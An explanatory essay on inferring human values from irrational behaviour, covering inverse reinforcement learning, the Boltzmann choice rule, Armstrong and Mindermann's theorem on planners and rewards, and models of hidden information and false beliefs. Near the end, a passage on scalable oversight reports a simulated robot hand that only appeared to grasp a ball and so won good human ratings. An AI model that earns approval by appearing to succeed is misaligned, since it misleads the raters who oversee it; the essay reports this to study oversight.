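# Inferring what people value when their behaviour is not rational: one-attitude and two-attitude models

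## What reward inference assumes about the person observed

Reward inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they do. The observer is usually a computer program, and the result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how good it is for the person. In machine learning, the task is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces IRL to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Economists had arrived at much the same mathematics by the late 1980s because they wanted to forecast how people would respond to untried taxes and prices, and records of past behaviour were not enough for that.

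### Reward, policy and planner

A woman cycles to work on dry days and takes the bus when it rains. Her reward function assigns numbers to what matters to her about the trip: the time it takes, the money she spends and whether she arrives wet. Her policy specifies what she does, or how likely she is to do it, in each situation, including mornings when her bicycle has a flat tyre. Her planner is the process that turns the reward function into the policy. It need not be sophisticated. She might think through the consequences for the whole day, but she might also just glance out of the window or do what she did yesterday. The observer sees only samples of the policy, which are her choices on particular days.

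A copy of her policy would be enough to predict her ordinary mornings, but it would be useless once the bus company doubled its fares. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason to infer rewards. A copied policy stays tied to the conditions of its training, while a reward function can, in principle, carry over to new ones. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to the routes that travellers took on 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

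To get from behaviour to reward, the observer assumes a planner and runs it in reverse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe IRL algorithms in just these terms, as inverting a model of behaviour. Forwards, the model takes a reward function and gives the probability of each action. Backwards, the observer holds the recorded actions fixed and asks which reward functions would have made them likely. The Bayesian version, as *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) sets it out, is one line:

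P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

Here R is a candidate reward function, D is the recorded behaviour, and P(R) is how plausible the candidate was before any behaviour was observed. The likelihood, P(D | R), contains the assumptions about how the person chooses. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that using a different model of the person, including a model of an irrational person, changes the likelihood but leaves the rest of the calculation the same.

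Preference inference is the wider task of working out what someone prefers from their choices, ratings or other behaviour. Its best-known use today is in training language models, where annotators compare pairs of answers and a program fits a reward function to the comparisons.

### The Boltzmann rule

The usual choice for the middle term is the Boltzmann rule, named after a distribution in statistical mechanics. Better options get chosen exponentially more often:

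P(a) = exp(β × R(a)) / Σ exp(β × R(b))

The sum runs over every available option b, including a. The parameter β measures the person's reliability, meaning how closely their choices follow the rewards. Much of the literature calls it the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that they pick the best option approaches 1 (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*).

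Suppose an office worker buys a snack every afternoon from a machine that sells apples and crisps, and that an apple is worth 2 to him and crisps 1. With two options the formula shrinks to

P(apple) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(apple) − R(crisps))))

and the gap in reward is 1. At reliability 1 this gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), so he buys the apple about 73% of the time. At reliability 2 it gives 1 / (1 + 0.14), about 88%. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use the same two-option formula for annotators who compare a language model's answers. When actions have consequences down the line, R(a) gives way to the total reward the person can expect after taking action a and planning well from then on.

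Rawat and Rust find two explanations in the literature for why he sometimes buys the crisps. In the economists' version, he makes no mistakes. He has passing cravings that the observer cannot see, and if they follow the extreme-value distribution, his choices fit the Boltzmann rule exactly. In the first Bayesian version of IRL, by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, the randomness comes from errors in optimising. Both explanations predict the same frequencies for a single choice between two snacks, so knowing that he buys the crisps on 27% of afternoons cannot show whether they were what he most wanted on those days or a mistake.

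### Reading rewards off frequencies

Rearranging the two-option formula gives the observer's side of the calculation:

log( P(apple) / P(crisps) ) = β × (R(apple) − R(crisps))

The observer counts purchases and takes the natural logarithm of the odds. The result is about 1 for 73% against 27%, and about 2 for 88% against 12%. Bayes' rule is useful when there are few observations, because the frequency is then uncertain. Suppose the worker has bought seven apples and three bags of crisps, the observer takes β to be 1, and three hypotheses start out equally likely: the apple is better by 1, the two snacks are equal, or the crisps are better by 1. After the ten purchases, the hypotheses have probabilities of about 68%, 31% and 1%. The crisps are now very unlikely to be better by 1, but ten purchases are not enough to rule out that the worker values the snacks equally.

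Neither the absolute level of reward nor the split between reliability and reward can be recovered from such data. Adding 100 to the reward for both snacks leaves every frequency unchanged, since only the difference enters the formula. Reliability and reward can't be separated because the left-hand side gives only their product. A frequency of 88% fits a gap of 1 at reliability 2 and a gap of 2 at reliability 1 equally well. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) analyses this ambiguity in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, a careful player with little at stake behaves just like an erratic player with a lot at stake. The paper fixes the overall size of the reward by convention, then solves for reliability. If the convention is wrong, the estimate of reliability is off by the same factor, but the relative weights on the different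 features of the game are unaffected.

That is often all the observer needs, but it depends on β being the same for every choice. If the worker prefers apples to crisps 73% of the time and crisps to biscuits 88% of the time, a constant β implies that the gap in reward is twice as large for the second pair as for the first. If β varies between pairs, perhaps because he pays more attention to some choices than to others, the observer can no longer compare the gaps. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that any rewards that rank each pair correctly will then fit his choices, given a suitable β for each pair, so more comparisons of the same sort do not help.

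### Wanting and believing

The formula rests on an old account of action, found in decision theory and in the philosophical tradition that follows David Hume. It explains what a person does by what she wants and what she thinks will bring it about. For example, she takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and thinks it will rain. Neither the desire nor the belief explains the action alone. In the mathematical version, desires are rewards on outcomes and beliefs are probabilities. The value of an action is the sum of the rewards of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely the person thinks that outcome is.

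An observer therefore cannot infer desires from behaviour without assuming something about beliefs. In the snack machine example, if the worker thinks the apple slot jams half the time, an apple is still worth 2 to him, but pressing the apple button is worth only 1, the same as the crisps, so he presses each button equally often. An observer who knows that the slot works, and assumes the worker knows it too, gets log-odds of zero and concludes that he has no preference. The inferred reward function then reflects the worker's false belief as well as his tastes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when the model leaves out something that drives the choice, the learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that have nothing to do with taste.

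Most applications avoid the problem by assuming that the person's beliefs are accurate, which economists call rational expectations. Occasionally the observer can instead assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, where the server almost certainly wants to win the game. Given that reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the observer can infer from the direction of the serves what each player believes about the chance of winning with each kind of serve.

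### What a consistent person looks like

The standard model also needs the person to be consistent. Her desires must not change while the observer collects data, and each option must have one value regardless of the alternatives, so that all options fall on a single scale. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the counterexample of a film viewer who tries many genres before finding that she likes thrillers best. Her taste may be constant, but her early choices are a poor guide to it. They show that if the observer can assume only that the viewer's average shortfall from her best choice shrinks to zero over time, the observer can learn which option is best for her, but no method can guarantee to recover how much better it is.

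Reward inference assumes that a person has one set of beliefs, so that the same probabilities guide what she says and what she does. It also assumes that she will still want to carry out her plans when the time comes. Models usually ensure this with exponential discounting, which reduces the value of a future reward by the same fraction for each day of delay. Suppose the fraction is 10% and she can have a reward of 10 on Saturday or 12 on Sunday. On Saturday morning, Sunday's reward is worth 10.8 to her, so she prefers to wait. She also prefers to wait when she considers the choice on the Monday before, because both values are smaller by the same factor.

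Standard IRL also assumes that she looks ahead without limit. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption for 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. They allowed the model's foresight to be short and to vary with the situation. On episodes not used for fitting, the share of actions predicted correctly rose from 55% to 65% on the street and from 63% to 72% on the highway. The reward function they recovered was consistent with the standard method's, so the improvement seems to have come from the change to the planner.

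### Random error and systematic departure

The Boltzmann rule allows only for random mistakes that are most common when little is at stake, and it assumes the person still chooses the better of two options at least half the time. Such mistakes average out over many choices, so after a thousand afternoons the observer's estimate of the gap in value between apples and crisps will be close to the truth.

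Now suppose that the crisps are at eye level, and that the worker grabs them on 70% of afternoons although the apple is worth more to him. When the apple has the higher reward, the rule allows him to choose crisps at most 50% of the time, for any β of zero or more. An observer who keeps the rule must therefore conclude that he likes crisps better, and further data only make the observer surer. This is a systematic departure, meaning an error in the same direction each time.

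On many questions, most people choose the wrong answer. Horter and colleagues use the Linda problem, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, as an example. After reading about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, most people judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An observer with a single fixed β would have to treat the majority answer as the better one. Lowering β for such questions makes the observer give the answers less weight, but the observer still can't infer that the minority answer is better.

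*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tests whether some reward function, however odd, can still reproduce behaviour well enough to be useful. The researchers generated 100 trips by a simulated driver with limited attention and searched for the rewards, reliability, rate of random choice and discounting that fitted them best. Even the best fit failed to capture how the driver behaved. This one scenario was picked to show that such failures exist, so it is little evidence of how common they are. A more general check is to test the Boltzmann rule on people whose reward is already known. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) point out in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that if the rule cannot explain what people do when the observer knows the reward, it cannot recover the right reward from behaviour alone.

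Some departures from rationality are even harder to describe as one set of wants plus errors. A dieter plans to eat kale for dinner, passes a donut shop on the way and eats a donut. A visitor to a glass walkway sincerely says that the glass is safe but will not step on it. A hiring manager picks the first candidate over the second and the second over the third, then picks the third over the first. No set of scores with one number per candidate can match all three of the manager's choices.

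## Stating the assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Every evening, a woman stops at a donut shop on her way home from work and eats a donut. Whether an assistant should plan her route past the shop depends on whether the donut is a treat or a lapse. If she reliably does what is best for her, it is a treat. Developers who would rather not assume that might try to learn both her planner and her reward function from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that they cannot do this by observation alone, however long they watch her.

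### One observation, two unknowns

Their set-up is generous to the observer, who already knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never come up. Further observation has nothing to add. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so the observer has to solve

p(R) = π

where π is the known policy and both p and R are unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and a reward function compatible with the policy if together they solve this equation. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two fit. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

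At least three pairs fit the donut eater.

| Planner | Reward for eating / walking past | Best route for her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the best option | 1 / 0 | Past the shop |
| Picks the worst option | −1 / 0 | Away from the shop |
| Eats a donut whatever it is worth | 0 / 0 | Either |

All three predict a donut every evening. The planner in the last row produces the same behaviour whatever the reward, so it would fit just as well if a donut were worth 1 or −1 to her.

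The assistant can't avoid this problem by hedging. If it picks a route past the shop, she loses nothing if the first row is right and 1 if the second is. Avoiding the shop reverses these losses, and tossing a coin gives an average loss of 0.5 either way. More generally, for any reward function R, the assistant's shortfall under R and its shortfall under −R add up to the difference between the best and worst it could do under R, so one of the two is at least half that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals.

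Bayesian IRL has the same gap. When the planner is unknown, the likelihood becomes an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The observer has to supply P(p), the plausibility of each planner, before the calculation can start. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. They call what the observer must add a normative assumption. It determines what counts as the person's value and what counts as her mistake.

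Even the Boltzmann rule needs an assumption that behaviour cannot supply. The office worker's snack purchases fit equally well if his reliability, β, is −1 instead of 1 and both rewards change sign, which would mean he tends to pick what is worse for him. We infer that he prefers apples only because everyone assumes β is positive. That assumption is very reasonable, but his purchases don't support it.

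### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Researchers call theorems of this type no-free-lunch theorems. They often have little practical importance because they give every possibility equal weight. For example, every sunrise so far is compatible with a universe in which the sun stops rising tomorrow, but we disregard that universe because a simpler one explains the same sunrises. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that choosing the simplest planner and reward that fit the behaviour does not solve the problem here.

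They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the thing in question. Start with a program that computes the donut eater's policy. A line or two more will turn it into a complete planner-reward pair, in any of these ways:

- A perfectly rational planner, with a reward function that restates the behaviour. It gives 1 for whatever the policy would do in the situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
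- An anti-rational planner, which picks the action with the lowest reward, together with the same reward function negated.
- A planner that runs the policy and ignores its input, with a reward of zero everywhere.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. Each implies that the woman is always right, is always wrong, or has nothing to be right or wrong about.

To see that hardly anything can be simpler, take any compatible pair at all. Running its planner on its reward function produces the policy, so a program for the pair is already nearly a program for the policy. Each degenerate pair, in turn, is only a line or two longer than the policy. Therefore

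K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c

where K is complexity and c is a constant that depends on the programming language. The constant is a real loophole, since a rigged language could give the correct pair a one-symbol name. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as finding a maximum or inserting a minus sign.

Even if we ruled out the degenerate pairs by hand, another wrong pair would remain. We can construct it from the correct pair by negating the reward function and altering the planner to flip the sign of any reward function before using it. The two minus signs cancel, so the new pair predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple, but under it everything that was good for the woman is bad for her. The extra minus signs do not reliably count against the wrong pair, because which pair needs them depends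 partly on notation. For example, engineers often write a route planner to minimise a penalty instead of maximising a reward. The routes are the same, and somebody still has to specify that a low penalty is good.

The weakest part of the paper is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that a reasonable pair, one that separates wants from mistakes roughly as people would, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of detail about error. In anchoring experiments, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to specify how large that effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

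But a person's policy is very complex too, and the conjecture needs the reasonable pair to be more complex than the policy. If the woman's brain represents what she wants and then pursues it imperfectly, the shortest program for her behaviour might work the same way. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program and would be slightly longer. The argument may also prove too much, because a similar one applies to physics. A single "law" that lists every event would fit the evidence as well as the usual division into laws and starting conditions, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The paper's best answer is that a reasonable pair contains extra information about how far each choice falls short of the best one, whereas in the degenerate pairs this shortfall is the same everywhere. The information is extra only if no short program could compute it from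 the policy. Nobody has found such a program, which is some evidence for the conjecture. The problem with the minus signs does not depend on the conjecture.

Perhaps a better measure of simplicity would favour planners that resemble human ones. One candidate also counts running time, since brains have to be quick. But the planner that ignores reward is as fast as the policy. The rational degenerate pair looks slower because it runs the whole policy once for every action it considers, though Armstrong and Mindermann show that it and the remaining pair can be nearly as fast if the planner may read the reward function's source code. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, doesn't help, since each degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs,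 but it allows hybrids that use one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

A reader of Armstrong's blog post on the result suggested a more promising approach, looking for a simple reward function that the planner pursues effectively, but then noticed that such a search tends to find simple things that people pursue as a means to something else. For example, we might infer that someone who saves for forty years to support her children wants money for its own sake.

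### Ordinary ambiguity in IRL

Reward functions are ambiguous even when the planner is known, though less so. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as the choice of zero point and scale, but some of it matters. Rawat and Rust point out that a policy does not determine reward, beliefs and discounting without further restrictions. For example, an observer can add a bonus to the reward at one step and take it back at a later one without changing the person's best plan, so her behaviour cannot reveal the change.

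Observing someone in more environments can reduce this kind of ambiguity. Suppose a man always walks home through a park. He might enjoy the park, or it might just be the shortest way. If the council opens a shorter path along the main road and he keeps to the park, the second explanation fails. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that observing optimal behaviour across a full range of environments resolves the ambiguity, except for the reward's zero point and scale. The result depends on assuming that the behaviour is optimal, which fixes the planner, so only the reward can explain each new choice.

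If the donut shop moves across the road and the woman crosses over to it, the observer can rule out the planner that makes her eat only what is on her side of the street. But the observer still can't conclude that donuts are good for her. A planner that makes her eat any donut within 200 metres, whatever it is worth, fits the new evidence and is compatible with every reward function. New environments rule out particular pairs of planner and reward function, but for each reward function there is always another planner that fits the evidence.

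### Shared judgement, speech and brain data

People often agree when they interpret one another's behaviour. Most would say, for example, that being drunk makes someone less rational. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. This seems right, and it makes their agreement a useful source of assumptions. But people also disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles on which common choices conflict with standard decision theory. People disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

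In the comments under Armstrong's post, a reader suggested that a few obvious constraints might be enough. He had picked up a knife in the kitchen that morning and made a sandwich with it, so we can reject any account on which he would rather have stabbed himself. He thought a large collection of such examples should rule out most of the dangerous reward functions. Armstrong agreed that a handful of constraints rules out the degenerate pairs, but he thought that many other wrong pairs would survive, and that anyone who added examples until only the right one was left would have written the reward function by hand. Both agreed that the labels for the examples have to come from somewhere, but the reader expected a program to generalise from a data set of reasonable size. The theorem does not settle this disagreement, because how far a program generalises from labelled examples is an empirical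 question.

The donut eater could also tell the observer that she wishes she could stop. Most people would give this a lot of weight, but it doesn't change the formal result, because speaking is an action like any other. The rational degenerate pair adds a reward for saying "I wish I could stop" after a donut. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes two ways this might go in practice. On the optimistic view, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases are enough for a program to learn roughly how the two differ. It can then use psychology papers and novels as evidence about what people want, and not only as more behaviour to predict. On the pessimistic view, preferences and biases are too entangled for this to work. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste and has little in common with hindsight bias or racial bias. A program might then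 sort its training examples correctly and go wrong soon after. Making it more intelligent would not help, because the problem is how the categories are defined.

Sammy Martin, commenting on that post, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same beliefs and preferences lie behind both, differences between them must come from bias, so the comparison could reduce the number of labels an observer needs. Martin accepts that some would still be needed. The woman eats the donut and disapproves of eating it, and the observer still has to decide which is closer to her values.

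Brain data is a stronger reply, because the theorem concerns only behaviour, and two minds that behave identically may work differently inside. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker hand in which Alice has a full house that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. Estimating card probabilities is a different process from judging Bob's manner, so someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning might tell which she was using.

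An observer who can see all of an agent's parts may still not know what they mean. In a talk on the result, Armstrong drew a diagram of an agent in which knowledge and preferences both feed into action, then erased the labels. The two boxes play the same role in the diagram, so they can be swapped. His blog post describes a machine whose complete program is known. It presses one button until somebody flips a switch, then presses another button until the next flip. The machine may want to press the first button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery would. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys. The program is so short that there is nothing else inside to examine. A human brain has far more structure, which should rule out many readings, but an observer would still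 need to assume which structures count as wanting.

### Learning the assumptions people already use

In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong concedes that Alice's friends would soon work out what she wants from how she responds to Bob's flirting, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. But he argues that they can tell only because they assume she is human in the usual way. An Alice who wants love yet behaves in every situation like someone who wants money is logically possible, but nobody would recognise her as human. He concludes that inferring values is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People already hold the normative assumptions and largely share them, so a program could extract these assumptions and apply them to anyone, whereas learning one person's values directly does not help with the next person.

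A commenter objected that this only moves the problem. An imperfect brain also carries out the procedure by which people read each other, so that procedure is no easier to identify than the values were. Armstrong agreed that it is no easier, but he did not think either task was insoluble. He proposed defining the target by what happens inside the brain. People build small mental models of situations and, within them, mark some actions or outcomes as better than others. Armstrong would treat each model, together with its marks, as a basic unit of preference. The commenter found this more specific but still saw gaps. For example, when one person imagines another's point of view, the first person's brain contains models and marks that belong to the second. The commenter also expected most neuroscientists to say that their methods would not be up to the task within ten years, but still found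 this the most promising approach to learning values.

Armstrong has also sketched what a written-down model of human irrationality might contain. The modelled person revises only some of her beliefs when she learns something new, and revises them by too much or too little. Most possible actions never occur to her. She consists of several agents with different reward functions, and the situation determines how much weight each one gets. She occasionally examines herself and moves closer to the person she would like to be. Armstrong wanted people to recognise every part of the model, because he holds that their own understanding defines what counts as a bias. The model easily accounts for the donut eater, since the agent that wants sugar gets most of the weight outside the shop. But a model with this many adjustable parts could fit almost any behaviour, so most of the settings would have to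 come from assumptions.

The theorem still applies to the proposal, and Armstrong does not claim otherwise. The proposal replaces a very large set of assumptions with one that people can examine and dispute, namely that human judgements about wants and mistakes, suitably combined, are the standard to meet. Developers already apply that standard informally. In his talk, Armstrong gave the example of a programmer whose clickbait filter removes an article it should have kept. The programmer fixes this as a "bug", but it counts as a bug only because of the programmer's own opinion of the article.

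### What later theory adds

Later work mostly assumes less about the planner, but still assumes one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for instance, still have to assume that their film viewer improves over time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers people who may rationally choose without paying full attention, because gathering information takes effort. It lists inequalities that a person's choices satisfy if, and only if, some combination of rewards and attention costs explains them. If the choices violate any of these inequalities, an observer can conclude that this planner is wrong for that person. Satisfying them all is weaker evidence that the planner is right, because the same choices would also fit other planners with other rewards.

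Another approach is to change how people express their preferences instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people who give feedback to a learning system can be led to express their preferences in the way the system assumes. When this works, their answers fit the assumption better, but the assumption may still be a poor account of what they value.

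In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) come closest to stating the assumption openly. Their method learns from several people who pursue the same reward function, none of whom need be good at it. The observer declares an upper bound on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and the method keeps every reward function consistent with all the bounds. Adding people can only shrink this set. If their mistakes are varied enough, the behaviour that is best under the reward function they actually pursue can turn out to be best, or close to it, under every reward function that remains, even though nobody in the data behaves that well.

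They tested this on a simulated grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated person knew only one. Under the recovered reward function, the truly best behaviour scored below the highest-scoring behaviour by 0.389 with one person and by 0.043 with twenty. A standard method based on the Boltzmann rule treated the shared mistakes as preferences, so its shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

The bounds come from outside the data, so the same behaviour can support different conclusions about the donut eater's rewards. Suppose her rewards for eating and for walking past are not negative and add up to 1, as in the paper's theory. If the observer assumes she makes no mistakes, eating must be worth at least 0.5. A bound of 0.2 allows eating to be worth as little as 0.4, with walking past at 0.6. A bound of 1 rules out no reward function.

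When the bounds are unknown, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest treating them as adjustable settings, starting loose and tightening them while checking the system's performance. This works if performance can be measured independently, as it can for the arithmetic problems on which they also tested the method. For the donut eater, any such measure would already have to include a view on whether she should be eating donuts. A reward function that values everything equally also satisfies any bound. To choose among the reward functions that satisfy the bounds, the method therefore needs a further assumption, based on a comparison policy that the observer knows, or assumes, to be much worse than what the people in the data did.

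## Explaining behaviour with one set of beliefs and desires plus a bias

A one-attitude model gives the person a single set of beliefs and a single set of desires. It can still explain a lot of odd behaviour if the observer adds a specific departure from rationality, such as a false belief or a habit of overvaluing whatever is immediately available. Before adding one, the observer should check whether the behaviour was odd at all. Each addition is an assumption about what counts as a mistake, but it also predicts where the odd behaviour should appear and where it should stop, so the observer can test it before supposing anything more complicated.

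### Observations missing from the record

Suppose treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is best for everyone else. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, and doctors always choose correctly. If the hospital's database leaves out blood pressure, an observer sees apparently identical patients getting B 75% of the time and A 25%. At reliability 1, the Boltzmann rule implies that B is better by about 1.1 and that every use of A is a mistake. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how good decisions can look bad when the data lack something the decision-maker saw.

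Economists use the same idea when they attribute the office worker's occasional crisps to cravings the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust point out that economists need something like it, because an optimal plan almost always picks one definite action in each situation, yet the policies researchers estimate from data are nearly always random.

Benac and colleagues ask how much information would have to be missing for the recorded decisions to look right. They call their method minimum-perturbation IRL. It gives each episode, such as one patient's stay in intensive care, its own adjustment to a shared reward function:

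reward in episode n = shared reward + Σ (closeness to centre k) × z(n, k, action)

The centres are points in the space of recorded observations, such as a certain hour of the stay with certain vital signs. Near a centre, the numbers z raise or lower the reward for particular actions, but only in that episode. In the blood pressure example, the reward for treatment A would get a positive adjustment when patients have low blood pressure. The size of an episode's adjustment is the sum of the absolute values of its z.

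The model is fitted in two stages, starting with ordinary IRL with every z set to zero. In the second stage, the shared reward function is frozen and small adjustments are fitted to make the recorded actions look close to optimal. Freezing the reward function ensures that the adjustments explain only what the recorded observations could not. Large adjustments must be penalised, because an unlimited adjustment could encode every action in the episode and make any behaviour look optimal.

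In simulated journeys, the size of the adjustment grew with the amount of hidden information. When a hidden signal told the traveller whether to turn left or right, standard IRL predicted 67.9% of the actions around the turning. Adjustments with an average size of 1.2 raised this to 99.6%. Adding a second turning governed by the same signal left the average size about the same, at 1.1, but giving each turning its own signal increased it to 2.7.

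Benac and colleagues then used real records of clinicians treating low blood pressure in intensive care. Standard IRL matched 55% of treatment decisions when given only the time, and 63% when given all 14 recorded clinical variables as well. The adjustments brought both figures to about 90%, but their average size fell from 13.7 to 5.6 when the clinical variables were included. Adding only variables that barely predict treatment hardly changed the average size.

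The clinicians' decisions look much more consistent if we suppose that they knew things the database lacks, such as what they noticed at the bedside. The method does not show that they knew these things, because it assumes their decisions were close to optimal and calculates what else must then be true. The observer has to decide whether to trust that assumption or the record. If two equally informed doctors had different habits, the method would also need different adjustments for their patients.

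Unseen information cannot explain odd behaviour when the observer has seen everything the person saw. In the Linda problem, for example, the observer can read the same short description as the participants, yet most participants pick an answer that cannot be right.

### False beliefs

Someone can also see everything relevant and still be wrong about the world. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that infers a person's desires, beliefs and biases together, then compared its conclusions with those of ordinary people. In their examples, a walker in a small town drawn as a grid chooses where to eat from a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop.

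In one episode, the walker sets out along the shortest route to the cafe but turns off and eats at the second donut shop, although the first was closer to the starting point. In another, the walker takes a longer route than necessary to the cafe. If the walker knows the town and the two donut shops are equally good, neither walk is an efficient way to reach any destination, so a standard model can explain them only as noise.

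Evans and colleagues describe each candidate person by five things: the rewards for the restaurants, the beliefs about which are open, the reliability of choice, the strength of discounting, and a type. The type specifies whether she discounts future rewards at all and, if so, whether she foresees how discounting will affect her later choices. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule when she sees something new:

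P(shop is open | what she sees) ∝ P(shop is open) × P(what she sees | shop is open)

The person in the model chooses by the Boltzmann rule, given her beliefs. Evans and colleagues used Bayesian inference to work back from choices to the components of the model, initially treating all values of each component within set limits as equally plausible. They wrote the candidate models as short computer programs, which makes it easy to add other biases.

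Suppose the noodle shop is closed and the observer doesn't know whether the walker realises this. Another possible explanation for the long way round is then that she was heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and carried on to the cafe. If the observer assumes she strongly believed it was open, the walk is most likely when she also likes noodles a lot. If the observer assumes she knew it was closed, the observer learns nothing from the walk about how much she likes noodles. The model therefore gives probabilities for combinations of beliefs and desires, instead of settling the beliefs first.

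To see whether people reason in this way, Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain the donut walk and 40 to explain the detour, without telling them what the walker liked or knew. People answered in their own words, and the researchers sorted the explanations into categories that matched parts of the model. Typical explanations of the donut walk were that he did not know about the closer shop, that he liked the second shop more, or that he could not resist the temptation as he passed.

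Few explanations fell outside the categories. For both walks, the model's three highest-scoring explanations were also the three that people gave most often. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. In the model, this is because temptation explains the walks only if the rewards fall within a narrow range, whereas ignorance of the closer donut shop explains them for many different rewards. The agreement shows that the model's inferences resemble ordinary judgement, but not that either is correct, since the walkers were invented and had no real preferences to check against.

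#### Raters with mistaken beliefs about an AI system

False beliefs also matter when people rate the behaviour of AI systems that will learn from the ratings. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite a 2017 experiment by Amodei and colleagues in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it were holding it, so people gave it good ratings. An observer who knows what the raters believed can conclude that they like grasping, instead of taking the ratings at face value and concluding that they like hands in front of balls.

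Lang and Forré represent behaviour as a list of features, each of which can be present to some degree. The rater has a reward for each feature, and her rating depends on which features she believes are present:

rating = Σ (strength of the feature as she believes it to be) × (reward for the feature)

The real value of the behaviour is calculated from the same rewards, but with the actual strengths. If the observer knows her beliefs, the ratings give a set of equations to solve for the rewards.

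Suppose a rater gives 2 to a program that works and has no security holes, and also gives 2 to a program with a security hole because she overlooks it. If she has never noticed a hole in anything she rated, her ratings fit any reward for security holes, even a positive one. Then she rates a similar program, spots the hole and gives it −3. The observer can now infer that a hole is worth −5 to her and correct the earlier rating from 2 to −3. Lang and Forré prove more generally that ratings determine the real value of every possible behaviour if the combinations of features that the rater believes she has seen can be added and scaled to produce every combination that can occur.

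It is hard to know what the person believed, and Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify this exactly. They show that a broader model of the person's beliefs is enough, as long as it can represent everything the true model can and its own equations leave no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large pretrained AI models, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

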